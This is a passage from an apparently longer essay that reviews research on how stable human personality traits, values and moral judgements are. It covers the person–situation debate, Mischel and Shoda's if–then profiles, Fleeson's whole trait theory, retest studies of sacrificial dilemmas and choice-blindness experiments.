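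Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, combined 3,217 test–retest correlations from 152 studies. Over a gap of 6.7 years, the average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022) updates this with studies published since 2005, covering 178,503 people. It confirms that stability rises in early life but shows little further increase after about 25. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022) note in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* that researchers disagree about whether rank order becomes less stable in old age.

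These are high correlations for such long gaps, but they fall as the gap grows. In 1984 James Conley modelled the decline by multiplying the correlation by a fixed amount for each year that passes. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) gives his estimates, corrected for measurement error, as 0.98 over one year, 0.81 over ten and 0.36 over fifty. If Conley is right, someone's place among their classmates at 20 is only a rough guide to their place at 70. The decline is faster in an older set of small studies, for which Replication Index calculates a correlation of 0.96 over one year and about 0.65 over ten.

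People can also keep their rank order on a trait while the group's average changes. In *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, students' average agreeableness rose by a large amount, 0.72 standard deviations, over six years. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) The correlation between their first and last agreeableness scores was still 0.50.

In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) used surveys of 166,971 people in four countries to estimate how average traits change between the ages of 15 and 90. They estimated that extraversion falls by 0.78 standard deviations and conscientiousness rises by 0.48. The Big Five changed about as much as characteristics such as self-esteem, income and life satisfaction, and sometimes more. But 887 Americans who were asked how much various characteristics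 change over a lifetime rated the Big Five as changing less than nearly everything else. People seem to think personality is more fixed than it is, although Wright and colleagues did not ask about rank order, where the belief would be closer to the truth.

### Predicting grades, jobs and deaths

A stable questionnaire score might reflect only a stable opinion of oneself. Funder himself complains that many personality psychologists went back to comparing one questionnaire with another once they felt they had won the argument with Mischel. It therefore matters that trait scores also predict things that do not depend on how people describe themselves.

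Academic performance is one example. In *Revisiting the big five–academic performance association*, Dang, Cui and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 84 studies with 45,477 university students. Conscientiousness was the strongest predictor of academic performance, with a standardised coefficient of 0.20. If two students differ by one standard deviation in conscientiousness but are alike in the other four traits, the more conscientious one can expect results 0.20 standard deviations higher.

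Some traits also predict death, an outcome that is harder to fake. *Personality and Mortality Risk* (McGeehan, Sutin and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 569,859 people, of whom 43,851 died during follow-up. Its hazard ratios compare the risk of dying at a given time between people who differ on a trait, usually by one standard deviation. The ratio was 0.90 for conscientiousness, so more conscientious people had about a 10% lower risk. It was 0.97 for extraversion and 1.03 for neuroticism. Agreeableness had no reliable association with mortality, and the association for openness disappeared after a correction for bias in small studies.

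The true link with conscientiousness may be weaker than this, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. One correction for this bias moved the ratio from 0.90 to 0.97, which is statistically compatible with no effect, while another still left a significant effect. Four of the estimates adjusted for biological markers of health, and their average was also 0.97. The link could still be real. If conscientious people live longer because they smoke less and take their medicine, adjusting for their better health removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

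Broader studies mostly support the link between personality and life outcomes. Beck and Jackson (2021), in *A Mega-Analysis of Personality Prediction*, tested 14 personality characteristics against 14 later outcomes in health, education, work and social life, using data on 171,395 people from ten long-running surveys. After matching people on their backgrounds, they still found that personality predicted outcomes, with few differences between groups. Christopher Soto, a psychologist at Colby College, led a large project to repeat earlier findings of this kind. Most held up, according to Neuroscience News' *Most links between personality traits and life outcomes are replicable*, though the associations were often weaker than first reported. Using the same project's data, Soto (2021) later found in *Do Links Between Personality and Life Outcomes Generalize?* that most links held across gender,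 age and ethnicity, but many shrank once he allowed for the overlap between traits.

Averaging would lead us to expect modest correlations with such outcomes. A degree result or a lifespan reflects thousands of small acts, such as spending an evening studying or refusing a cigarette, and a weak tendency that influences all of them can add up to a visible effect. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that traits are too weak to matter. But someone can be self-disciplined without being good. Agreeableness, the Big Five trait closest to kindness, did not predict how long people lived, and few of these outcomes bear on whether someone would stop to help a stranger in a doorway.

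### What the averages are averages of

Mischel and Philip Peake replied for the situationists in 1982. They agreed that averaging over repeated occasions makes behaviour look stable, but said that Epstein had answered the wrong question. If a student is punctual for her morning lecture throughout October and November, her averages for the two months will agree closely. That shows that she behaves consistently over time in one kind of situation, but not that she also hands in her essays on time or keeps her promises to friends.

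Mischel and Peake repeatedly observed 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota, measuring 19 kinds of conscientious behaviour, including lecture attendance, punctuality and neatness. When they averaged the observations, measurements of the same behaviour at two different times typically correlated at about 0.65. The correlation between two different behaviours was about 0.08 for single observations and only 0.13 for averages. Mischel and Peake thought that people believe in broad traits because they notice how stable others are over time and mistake this for consistency across situations.

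A defender of traits can also apply the Spearman–Brown formula to the 19 behaviours. If the typical correlation between them is 0.13, the average of all 19 has a reliability of 0.74, so it makes sense to call some students more conscientious than others overall. The 0.23 from Hartshorne and May is also a correlation between different kinds of test, so an average of nine or thirty such tests is an average across situations. But the limit of √r applies here too, so even perfect knowledge of a student's overall conscientiousness would predict her behaviour in any one of these settings with a correlation of only about 0.36, however many times she was observed there.

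The two sides therefore disagree less about the numbers than about what counts as a broad trait. Conscientiousness and honesty qualify if a trait only has to produce a lasting ranking of people by their average behavior, but they mostly don't if it should let us predict with some confidence how someone will behave in a particular kind of situation. Virtue ethicists, and probably most people who call a friend honest, expect something closer to the second standard.

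Diener and Larsen could test the rejoinder on their own students because the reports included what each student was doing. For each student, they compared the average of the reports from one type of situation with the average from another type.

| What students reported | In conversation and alone | At work and at leisure |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Unpleasant feelings | 0.70 | 0.74 |
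| Pleasant feelings | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Being productive | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Being physically active | 0.11 | 0.47 |

Pleasant and unpleasant feelings were much more consistent across situations than Mischel and Peake's argument might suggest. Students who reported more pleasant feelings than others in company tended to report more when alone as well. But a separate rating of how cheerful or crabby students felt had a correlation of only 0.13 between company and solitude. What the students reported doing was less consistent, and how consistent it was depended on which situations one compared. The individual correlations are rough because there were only 42 students. The true correlation behind a figure of 0.11, for example, could easily be zero or 0.40. Still, the pattern fits both camps' evidence, since trait psychologists who ask people how they feel find much more consistency than situationists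 who watch what people do.

Doris has another reason to be unimpressed by averages, since moral judgements often depend on a single act. An accountant who deals honestly with 999 clients and robs the thousandth has an excellent average, but it would not excuse the theft to that client or to a court. For everyday qualities the average usually matters more, as W. W. Norton's chapter argues, since people choosing a flatmate care more about whether someone usually washes up than about what they do on a particular day. For grave acts the relevant figure is the average's correlation with one new act, which for honesty is at most 0.48.

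Even this limit is probably too generous for the cases that worry situationists most. The formula assumes that the new act is of the same general kind as the averaged acts. Six weeks of ordinary student life contain nothing like an order to keep shocking a man who is begging to be let out, so an average from those weeks may be a poor guide to who would refuse. It may even predict the opposite of what people do, since the more agreeable and conscientious participants in the French game-show version of Milgram's experiment gave stronger shocks.

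## Stable patterns in how a person's behaviour changes

Averaging many acts by one person cancels out chance, but it also removes the differences in their behaviour between situations, some of which may be typical of the person. In *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, Mischel (2004) imagines two people who are equally aggressive on average but differ in whom they are aggressive towards. One is aggressive towards people he has power over and unusually friendly to people who have power over him, and the other does the reverse.

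Mischel's 1968 book made him the best-known situationist in psychology, yet he came to regard the contest between persons and situations as futile. In 1973 he complained that readers had wrongly taken the book to imply that "people show no consistencies" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In his view, the way each person's behaviour changes with circumstances follows a stable pattern, called their if–then profile. For example, a boy might always shout if other children tease him and always go quiet if an adult tells him off.

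### Dividing up the variation

Psychologists can separate what a person contributes to behaviour from what the situation contributes by writing each score as a sum:

X = M + P + S + I + E

X is one person's score in one situation, and M is the average score across all people and situations. The other four terms are the person effect, the situation effect, their interaction, and error. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (Lakey, 2016) illustrates the method with made-up anxiety scores for three people.

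| | Giving a speech | First date | Funeral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6.7 |
| Person 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Average | 4.3 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

Take Person 2's score of 5 at the funeral. The overall average, M, is 5.9.

- The person effect, P, is −0.2, because Person 2's own average is 5.7. Across the three situations, she is slightly less anxious than average.
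- The situation effect, S, is +1.4, because the three people average 7.3 at funerals.
- The interaction, I, is −2.1. The first three terms predict a score of 7.1, and she scored only 5, so funerals trouble her much less than one would expect from her usual calm and from how funerals affect other people.
- Error, E, is whatever was peculiar to that day, such as a bad night's sleep. One score cannot separate it from the interaction. If Person 2 went to several funerals and was always about two points calmer than expected, the difference would be an interaction.

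Raw scores can be misleading about interactions. Lakey describes Person 1 as highly anxious at funerals but not when giving speeches, and her scores are 9 and 6. But the group as a whole also scores three points higher at funerals, so this gap is not unique to her. She stands out on first dates, where she is 1.8 points calmer than expected.

The size of each effect depends on what is being measured. Lakey reports that in 22 samples of people who filled in an anxiety questionnaire about specific situations, interactions between person and situation accounted for 17% of the variance, differences between people for 8% and differences between situations for 7%. When people rated how supportive their friends, relatives or teachers were, with each supporter treated as a situation, the interaction accounted for 62%, meaning that people mostly disagreed about who was supportive. In one study of self-reported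 Big Five traits, each of the three effects accounted for about 12%.

The same division helps explain the results of the honesty tests that Hartshorne and May gave to schoolchildren. Rescaling the scores so that every test has the same average and a variance of 1 removes the situation effect. A child's scores on two different kinds of test then have only the person effect in common, so the correlation of 0.23 between different kinds of test is the person effect's share of the variance. Scores on two tests of the same kind have both the person effect and the interaction in common. For two tests of copying from an answer key, the correlation was 0.79, so the interaction's share is 0.79 − 0.23, or 0.56, which leaves 0.21 for error.

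On these figures, most of what looked like inconsistency came from lasting differences in which tests each child cheated on. Doris's local traits are interactions of this kind. Someone who knew a child's average honesty perfectly could predict her behaviour in the next test with a correlation of at most 0.48, but someone who knew how she usually behaved in that kind of test could reach 0.89 (√0.79). These shares are rough, because the 0.79 comes from a single kind of test, which may have been more repeatable than the rest.

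### Mischel and Shoda's model

*A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) proposes an explanation of why people have different profiles. It describes a personality as a network of five kinds of mental unit: ways of interpreting people and events, expectations and beliefs, feelings, goals and values, and skills and plans. Features of a situation activate some units, which activate or suppress others until the network produces an action.

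Their example is someone waiting for the results of medical tests. She notices something she reads as a threat to her health and becomes anxious, and the anxiety makes her look for more signs of danger. The threat also activates a belief that she can do nothing about it, which makes her more anxious and leads her to expect the worst. Her expectations and anxiety set off whatever defensive habits she has. Another patient might notice the same thing but believe that treatment usually works, and phone the doctor with questions.

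In this theory, the connections in the network stay largely the same unless the person learns something, matures or undergoes a biochemical change, but different units are active from one moment to the next. A woman who becomes irritable when she feels ignored and a man who becomes irritable when people tell him personal stories may be equally irritable overall. Even if neither of them changes, she will be more irritable than he is in a quiet office and less irritable in a chatty one.

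How a person understands a situation matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who reacts defensively to criticism both at the office and at the bowling alley. An observer who classified situations by place would see two unrelated settings, but for this person they share an important feature, criticism.

Mischel and Shoda also built a computer simulation with 100 imaginary people, who differed only in how strongly their units were connected to each other and to the features of situations. When they put these people through 15 imaginary situations, most had stable profiles. Some also showed more of the behaviour than others on average, even though the program contained no unit for a general trait. This proves only that such a network could produce the patterns psychologists observe, but it undermines the common inference that a lasting difference in averages,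 like those Epstein found, must come from a single tendency that operates everywhere.

Values are only one part of the network, so a person could keep the same values but act on them only in some situations. Someone who cares about honesty might tell a friend an unwelcome truth but withhold one from a manager she expects to punish her for it. Her values and her fear of the manager would both be stable, and so would the difference in her behaviour.

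### Aggression at summer camp

The main evidence for lasting profiles comes from a study that Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright published in 1994. They observed children aged 7 to 13 at a residential summer camp that treated behaviour problems, particularly aggression and poor self-control. Over six weeks, observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours.

The researchers wanted to use situations that mattered to the children, so they first asked children and staff to describe other children at the camp. People often attached conditions to what they said, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". These conditions mostly concerned whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it was with an adult or another child. The team settled on five situations:

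- another child teased, provoked or threatened the child
- an adult warned the child
- an adult punished the child with time out from the group's activity
- another child made a friendly approach
- an adult praised the child

The researchers compared each child's behaviour with what was normal for the group in that situation. This removed the effect of the situation itself, such as most children being more aggressive when teased than when praised. They then drew up two profiles for each child from separate sets of occasions and calculated how closely the ups and downs in the two profiles correlated. If departures from the norm had been only noise around the child's general level, the average correlation would have been about zero.

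Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive when another child was friendly, and not especially so when an adult gave a warning. The correlation between each child's two profiles was 0.89 for Child 9 and 0.49 for Child 28. The table gives the average correlations for all the children, both for the five situations and for the three unpleasant ones alone.

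| Behaviour | All five situations | Three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Physical aggression | not calculated | 0.32 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Prosocial (friendly or helpful) talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |

All the figures in the middle column are statistically significant, so the profiles were not purely random. The last two figures in the right-hand column are not significant. Physical aggression has no figure for all five situations because only one child all summer became physically aggressive after praise.

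A profile correlation can be read as the share of the variation in the profiles that recurs. That share was about half for verbal aggression but only about a fifth for prosocial talk, the closest thing to kindness that the researchers measured. This is good evidence that children differ in when they lose their tempers, but much weaker evidence about kindness, which matters more to the argument about moral character.

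The choice of camp may also have affected the results. Children who need treatment for aggression may have more pronounced patterns of aggression than other children. The campers also lived with the same people for six weeks, so part of a child's profile may have reflected a feud with one cabin-mate rather than a lasting response to teasing.

Mischel and Shoda found some support outside the camp when they reanalysed Carleton College data on conscientiousness. Students who thought of themselves as consistent were no more consistent across situations than other students. But their if–then profiles had an average stability of nearly 0.5, while the profiles of students who thought of themselves as inconsistent were hardly stable. When people say they are consistent, they may mean that they reliably do certain things in certain places. Mischel and Shoda did this analysis more than a decade after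 the original study, and it covers only 63 students, so it needs repeating.

### A trait as a whole distribution

William Fleeson reconciled the two sides differently. In *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001), he proposed that a trait is the whole distribution of a person's behaviour. To measure this, participants rate their current behaviour several times a day on a scale of, say, 1 to 7. After a few weeks, a researcher can graph how often each person acted at each level of extraversion, from very quiet to very outgoing.

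Fleeson ran three such studies, each lasting two to three weeks. The typical participant regularly showed nearly every level of every Big Five trait. As he explains in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), people's behaviour varied as much as their emotions, which most of us think of as passing. Yet people's weekly averages on a trait correlated at about 0.9 from one week to another. He concluded that both sides were right, the situationists about single moments and the trait psychologists about averages.

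Later research confirms how much each person's behaviour varies. In *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality States?* (2023), which had more than 900 participants, differences between people accounted for only 16% to 26% of the variance in momentary behaviour. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites a range of 18% to 33% from earlier work. Both ranges are well below the 48% to 58% found in some other studies, and close to the correlation of 0.23 between honesty tests.

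Fleeson also found that people differ reliably in how much their behaviour varies. Some people usually stay close to their average, while others range widely. People whose extraversion varied more tended to react more strongly to cues in the situation. This finding agrees with Mischel's view that a person's changes in behaviour are part of their personality.

The spread of a person's behaviour around their average matters a great deal for moral behaviour. Suppose two people both average 5 out of 7 for kindness, and each person's scores follow a bell curve. The one with a standard deviation of 0.5 will almost never score below 3, while the one with a standard deviation of 1.5 will do so about 9% of the time. Anyone who depended on them would want to know about this difference, which their averages don't show.

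In *Whole trait theory*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015) combined this description of traits with the kind of explanation Mischel and Shoda offered. In their theory, a trait consists of the distribution of a person's states and the mental processes, such as interpretations and goals, that produce those states. A person might be extraverted because she often wants to make people laugh and often sees an opportunity to do it.

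*Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* (2024) used a daily diary to apply the theory to character strengths (good qualities such as kindness and bravery). If a virtue is treated as a distribution, a kind person can have unkind days. But a diary records only what people notice about themselves. A seminary student who walked past the man in the alley without realising he might be ill would not have recorded a failure of kindness that evening. Hartshorne and May's hidden tests are therefore better evidence about moral behaviour, even though they are almost a century old.

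### Newer tests of if–then links

In *Individual Differences in Contingencies Between Situation Characteristics and Personality States* (2022), Kuper, Breil and colleagues measured if–then links in ordinary adults. They combined five studies in which 952 people made 32,052 reports on their circumstances and behaviour. For each person, they estimated links such as how much more outgoing that person became when a situation seemed more sociable.

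People differed considerably in these links. The measurements had an average reliability of 0.47, and after correction for measurement error, the links had an average short-term stability of 0.43. They were therefore somewhat stable, but much less so than people's averages, which Fleeson found to be nearly the same from week to week. The links were also only weakly and inconsistently related to scores on trait questionnaires, so a questionnaire about how outgoing someone is reveals little about when they are outgoing.

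In daily life people choose many of their situations, which makes it hard to know whether two people respond differently to the same thing. Kuper, von Garrel and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Four Types of Person × Situation Interactions*, dealt with this by showing everyone the same material. One group of 622 people responded to 62 pictures of situations, and another of 818 responded to 62 videos filmed from a first-person view. The interactions between person and situation were large, meaning that people differed considerably in which situations drew stronger or weaker responses from them. Combinations of a Big Five trait and a feature of the situation, such as neuroticism and unpleasantness, explained very little of these differences.

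*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports two further studies, one of online group discussions with 189 people and the other of daily life with 1,596. In the daily-life data, all 45 links between how people saw a situation and how they behaved differed from person to person. Some links also reversed with the setting. When people felt they had a duty to carry out, they tended to be more outgoing at work but less outgoing at social gatherings. An if–then rule based only on duty would therefore be wrong in one of these two settings.

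The newer studies share the weakness of relying on a single method. *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables*, the German research funder DFG's summary of a project that Niclas Kuper began in 2024, says that nearly all work on links between situations and behaviour has done so, often using self-reports. The camp study is still unusual in having used observers.

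### Can the theory fail?

The psychologist John Johnson argued in 1999 that Mischel and Shoda had only renamed familiar ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his worry that psychologists would be content to "merely re-label common sense concepts with jargon". In his view, everyone already knew that people act on beliefs, desires and feelings, and that one person hates being teased while another hates being told what to do.

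Johnson's objection is fair when applied to the network of units, which the camp study did not test. The observers recorded what children did, not what they believed or wanted, and any theory that allows for lasting interactions would predict stable profiles. But the measurements are more than a relabelling, because no one could have known from common sense that a child's profile would be about half repeatable for verbal aggression and much less repeatable for prosocial talk.

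A stable profile can also be morally bad. The man in Mischel's example who is aggressive to people below him and friendly to people above him has a stable profile, but he is a bully. One of Milgram's participants might always obey when the experimenter is in the room and always refuse when he gives orders by telephone. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Harman and Doris could accept most of Mischel and Shoda's model and still say that most people lack the traditional virtues. Virtue ethicists who use the model therefore need separate evidence that people's behaviour changes for good reasons.

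A more serious difficulty, which Doris's local traits share, is that almost any behaviour becomes consistent if one adds enough conditions. Suppose a man returns a lost wallet on Monday and keeps one on Thursday. We might say that he is honest early in the week, or when the owner looks poor, or when he has had lunch. A profile with as many conditions as observations fits his past behaviour perfectly but gives no basis for predicting what he will do next. The reversal of the link between duty and extraversion shows how easily a researcher could be drawn into adding more conditions, even when each one is reasonable.

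Shoda and his colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by fixing their five situations and then checking each profile against other occasions, but those occasions were of the same five kinds. If personality is a lasting network that responds to the meaning of a situation, someone who understood a child's network should also be able to predict her behaviour in a kind of situation where nobody had observed her.

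Lakey describes a study in which students in three large classes rated the teaching of several instructors from short videos, then heard hour-long lectures from the same instructors later in the term. Each student's video ratings predicted which lecturers that student would find unusually good, even after accounting for how generously the student rated in general and how popular the lecturer was. The study thus predicted each student's profile of reactions, but only to instructors the student had already seen.

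Attempts to predict people's reactions from general categories have gone less well. One theory held that people who depend heavily on others would become depressed after trouble in a relationship, while self-critical people would become depressed after a failure. Early results were promising but have not replicated reliably. Lakey lists predictions about new situations among the unsolved problems. He also shows that poorly chosen categories can hide a strong pattern. If half of the dependent people react badly to quarrels and the other half to failures, their average reaction to each will be the same, although every individual has a clear profile.

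In a proper test, researchers would choose the relevant features of situations in advance, observe how each person responds to some situations, and then predict their responses to others that combine those features in new ways. With materials like the 62 pictures, they could learn a person's if–then links from 31 pictures and use them to predict responses to the other 31. The predictions would have to be more accurate than those based only on the person's average response and on how people in general respond to each picture.

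A researcher might conclude from several classroom tests that one child cheats to win praise and another to get things she wants. The researcher should then be able to predict which of them is more likely to keep a coin left in a puzzle box. If such predictions were no more accurate than those based on the children's average honesty scores, the profiles would only describe the children's past behaviour.

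## How stable human values and moral judgements are

The human–model contrast is a claim about values, but most of the evidence so far concerns traits and behaviour. Someone can be disorganised all her life, or give in when a scientist insists, and still care about the same things. The most direct way to test whether people's values are stable is to ask them what matters to them and ask again later.

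### Twelve years of the same questions

A Dutch survey panel regularly asks its members how important they find things like freedom, an exciting life and family security as guiding principles. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) analysed seven of these surveys from between 2008 and 2020, using the answers of the 1,599 people who completed all seven. It sorted the answers into nine of the ten values in an older version of Schwartz's circle.

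People who ranked high on a value in one survey tended to rank high in the next, one to three years later, with an average correlation of 0.53. Over the full 12 years it was 0.44. Both figures are lower than those for adults' personality traits, which correlated at 0.64 or more over nearly seven years.

However, the correlation barely falls as the gap between surveys grows. It was 0.53 between neighbouring surveys, which were two years apart on average, and 0.44 over 12 years. If each year multiplies the correlation by a fixed amount, as in Conley's model of traits, that amount is about 0.98, and two surveys on the same day would have correlated at only about 0.55. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation would therefore exist even with no gap, so it probably reflects rough measurement and the mood of the day more than changed priorities. The panel had only one question for each of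 two values. Dividing 0.44 by 0.55 to remove this noise gives a correlation of about 0.80 over 12 years, much like Conley's estimate for traits.

Leijen and colleagues also checked whether each person kept the same order of priorities. The average correlation between a person's first and last orderings was 0.61, but for a quarter of people it was below 0.47. Part of this agreement comes from priorities that almost everyone shares, such as putting kindness to friends and family above power. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, a study of teenagers, found an average correlation of 0.66 with the shared ordering included and 0.45 without it.

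The youngest adults in the Dutch panel changed most. Their orderings correlated at 0.48 on average, compared with 0.64 for people born between 1946 and 1964. As a group, they came to care more about security and the welfare of all people, and less about power and excitement. The average importance of achievement, conformity and pleasure did not change in any generation.

People who answer every survey for 12 years may be unusual. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) therefore included 10,860 members of the same panel, many of whom answered only a few times. It too found that adults' values change, and that younger adults' values change more. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) reports the same slow development in two long-running German studies.

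*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies that compared values before and after events such as starting university, emigrating or living through a war. The average change was about a third of a standard deviation. The largest change, 0.94 standard deviations in conservation values, followed war and terrorist attacks, but that figure came from only three samples. When only time had passed, values changed by 0.28 to 0.46 standard deviations. The changes after education (0.23 to 0.32) and emigration (0.20 to 0.22) were no larger, so there is little sign that studying or moving abroad changes people's values more than getting older does.

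These averages are uncertain. Results varied so much between studies that Pop and David doubt whether a single overall figure is meaningful. All four groups of values also show positive changes of similar size, although in Schwartz's theory openness to change should fall when conservation rises. Pop and David were looking for change in either direction, so the figures may measure how much average scores changed, whether up or down. If so, chance changes in small samples would have inflated the figures.

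### Do people act on their values?

In 2003 Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz compared people's values with how often they behaved in ways that express those values, as reported by the people themselves and by their partners or peers. The link was strong for tradition and stimulation but weak for benevolence, security, conformity and achievement. They suggested that social norms explain the difference. If everybody feels obliged to help a friend move house, even people who care little about kindness will help.

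Benevolence is the value closest to what Milgram and Darley and Batson studied, but its link with behaviour is among the weakest, which is awkward for the human half of the contrast. Norms can also lead people to behave better than their values alone would, however. Someone who relies on a colleague's kindness may be relying partly on the colleague's concern about what other people would think.

Groups of people can also differ much more in their stated moral judgements than in their behaviour. In a survey of American professors published by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust in 2014, 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists reported eating such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the professors outside philosophy.

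A group's average values can also change without a matching change in its average behaviour. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* followed pupils through the early years of primary school. The average importance they gave to self-enhancement (power and achievement) fell by more than half a standard deviation, while their achievement-related behaviour barely changed. These averages do not show whether children who valued self-enhancement more worked harder than their classmates.

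### The same dilemma a week later

If values guide judgements about particular cases, as they are supposed to, a person who reads the same case twice should judge it the same way unless she has learned something or thought again. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) tested this on 288 adults, nearly all British. The participants read six stories in which someone could cause one person's death to save several others, and rated whether the character should do it on a scale from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"). Six to eight days later they read the stories again, with only the characters' names changed to make the repetition less obvious.

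| What the character could do | Correlation between the two weeks | Rating changed | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a noise that draws a shark towards one swimmer instead of five | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Divert poisonous gas from five workers to one | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railway car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Kill a patient and give his organs to five others | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
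| Cut one hostage's throat so that the others can escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Smother a crying baby so that soldiers do not find the group | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Average | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

About half the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. In 14% of cases, the participant said one week that the character should act and the other week that they should not. In about another 11%, the participant moved to or from the neutral midpoint. The remaining changes, about a quarter of all ratings, affected only how strongly the participant held the same view.

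The organ story shows why a correlation alone can mislead. Fewer people changed their answer to it than to any other story, yet its correlation is among the lowest. Probably almost everyone condemned the surgeon, and when people's answers differ so little, a few large changes can lower the correlation a lot.

The reversals were spread across many participants rather than concentrated in a few. Just over half (54%) switched sides on at least one story, but only about 5% did so on three or more. If everyone had been equally likely to switch on any given story, about 41% would have switched on none, close to the actual 46%. Occasional reversals seem fairly normal.

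### Looking for a reason

People can have good reason to change their answers if they have reconsidered them, but such changes should usually last. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore asked the participants to judge the stories a third time after another week, and 241 people gave usable answers. Instead, people who had changed a rating between the first two weeks had about three times the odds of changing it in the third as people who had not. For changes of side, the odds were about five times as high.

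Other checks supported the same conclusion. People who scored high on open-minded thinking did not change their ratings any more than others did. Enjoying hard thinking and doing well on trick questions were only weakly linked to switching sides, and in opposite directions. The roughly 16% of participants who said that thinking about a story or discussing it had changed their mind accounted for about 17% of the changed ratings between the first two weeks, so they changed their answers about as often as everyone else.

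Growing confidence does not explain the changes either, since ratings that stayed on one side became more extreme only 45% of the time. The researchers did not test the influence of mood, tiredness or surroundings, which a situationist would suspect first. Indecision would produce the same pattern, because someone who finds both options terrible may lean one way one week and the other way the next without the situation causing the change.

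This is decent evidence that most of the changes did not come from careful thought, but it has limits. People often do not know why their judgements change, and the questionnaire on how much people enjoy hard thinking was unreliable. A participant might also have found a good reason for a judgement in the second week and a better reason against it in the third.

### How much of it is noise?

The retest figures that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected for other moral questions are not much better than those for sacrificial dilemmas, even though the dilemmas are meant to be difficult and so might produce unusually unstable answers. One widely used questionnaire asks people how far they agree with general statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its developers found correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 between two sittings, while another team found 0.46 to 0.75. Correlations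 for older tests of moral reasoning range from 0.44 to 0.72.

The closest comparison is a 2017 study by Erik Helzer and colleagues, who asked people for yes-or-no answers to five sacrificial dilemmas, then again at least eight days later. They also found a correlation of 0.66. The match is partly a coincidence, because Helzer's team correlated each person's average over the five dilemmas, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated answers to single dilemmas and then averaged the correlations. An average should be more stable than a single answer, for the reason Epstein gave about behaviour. But yes-or-no answers are cruder than a seven-point scale, which may have lowered Helzer's figure.

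Some of the movement is surely measurement noise. A person with a fixed view may answer 2 one week and 3 the next because the scale doesn't define exactly what a 2 means. This could easily account for most one-point changes, but it poorly explains the changes of side, which averaged 3.6 points on a scale whose ends are 6 points apart. Some of those may be careless mistakes. In the organ story, the few people who switched sides moved by 4.6 points on average, which looks more like misreading the scale than hesitation.

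Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's tables give correlations only between neighbouring weeks. These rose from 0.66 to 0.74, so people may have been settling into an answer. The correlation between the first and third weeks would help to separate noise from change. It would be about as high as the correlation between neighbouring weeks if people had fixed views and answered a little randomly, but lower if their views were drifting.

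Averaging over many dilemmas would cancel out much of this noise, as it does with acts. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that some researchers classify people's moral outlook from a single dilemma, and that about one person in seven would get a different classification a week later.

### Rewording the question and switching the answer

Only the names in the dilemmas changed between the two weeks. Other researchers have changed the wording deliberately. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the certain option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it over a gamble. When the same outcome was described as "400 people will die", 22% chose it.

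Each person saw only one version, but as with the dime in the phone booth, the gap between the groups implies a minimum. At least about half of such people would have chosen differently depending on the wording. In 2014 the Many Labs project, in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known experiments, confirmed the effect at roughly half its original size, which would lower that minimum to about a quarter.

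Showing the same person both wordings is a better test, but researchers need a baseline to interpret the results. If 20% of people switch sides when a researcher rewords a dilemma after a week, most of them might have switched anyway, since 14% do so when the wording stays the same. Helzer's team asked two further groups, of 130 and 327 adults, for 32 judgements each across eight contexts known to affect how willing people are to sacrifice one person for several. Differences between people remained strong across the contexts, much as Ana, Ben and Cleo kept their order when they all gave fewer coins under pressure.

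Some experiments change the person's answer rather than the question. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg of Lund University asked 160 people to fill in a survey on moral principles and current issues. A patch of paper on the clipboard secretly reversed the meaning of two statements, so that people who had agreed with a principle now seemed to have agreed with its opposite. Participants then had to explain some of their answers. 69% of them missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

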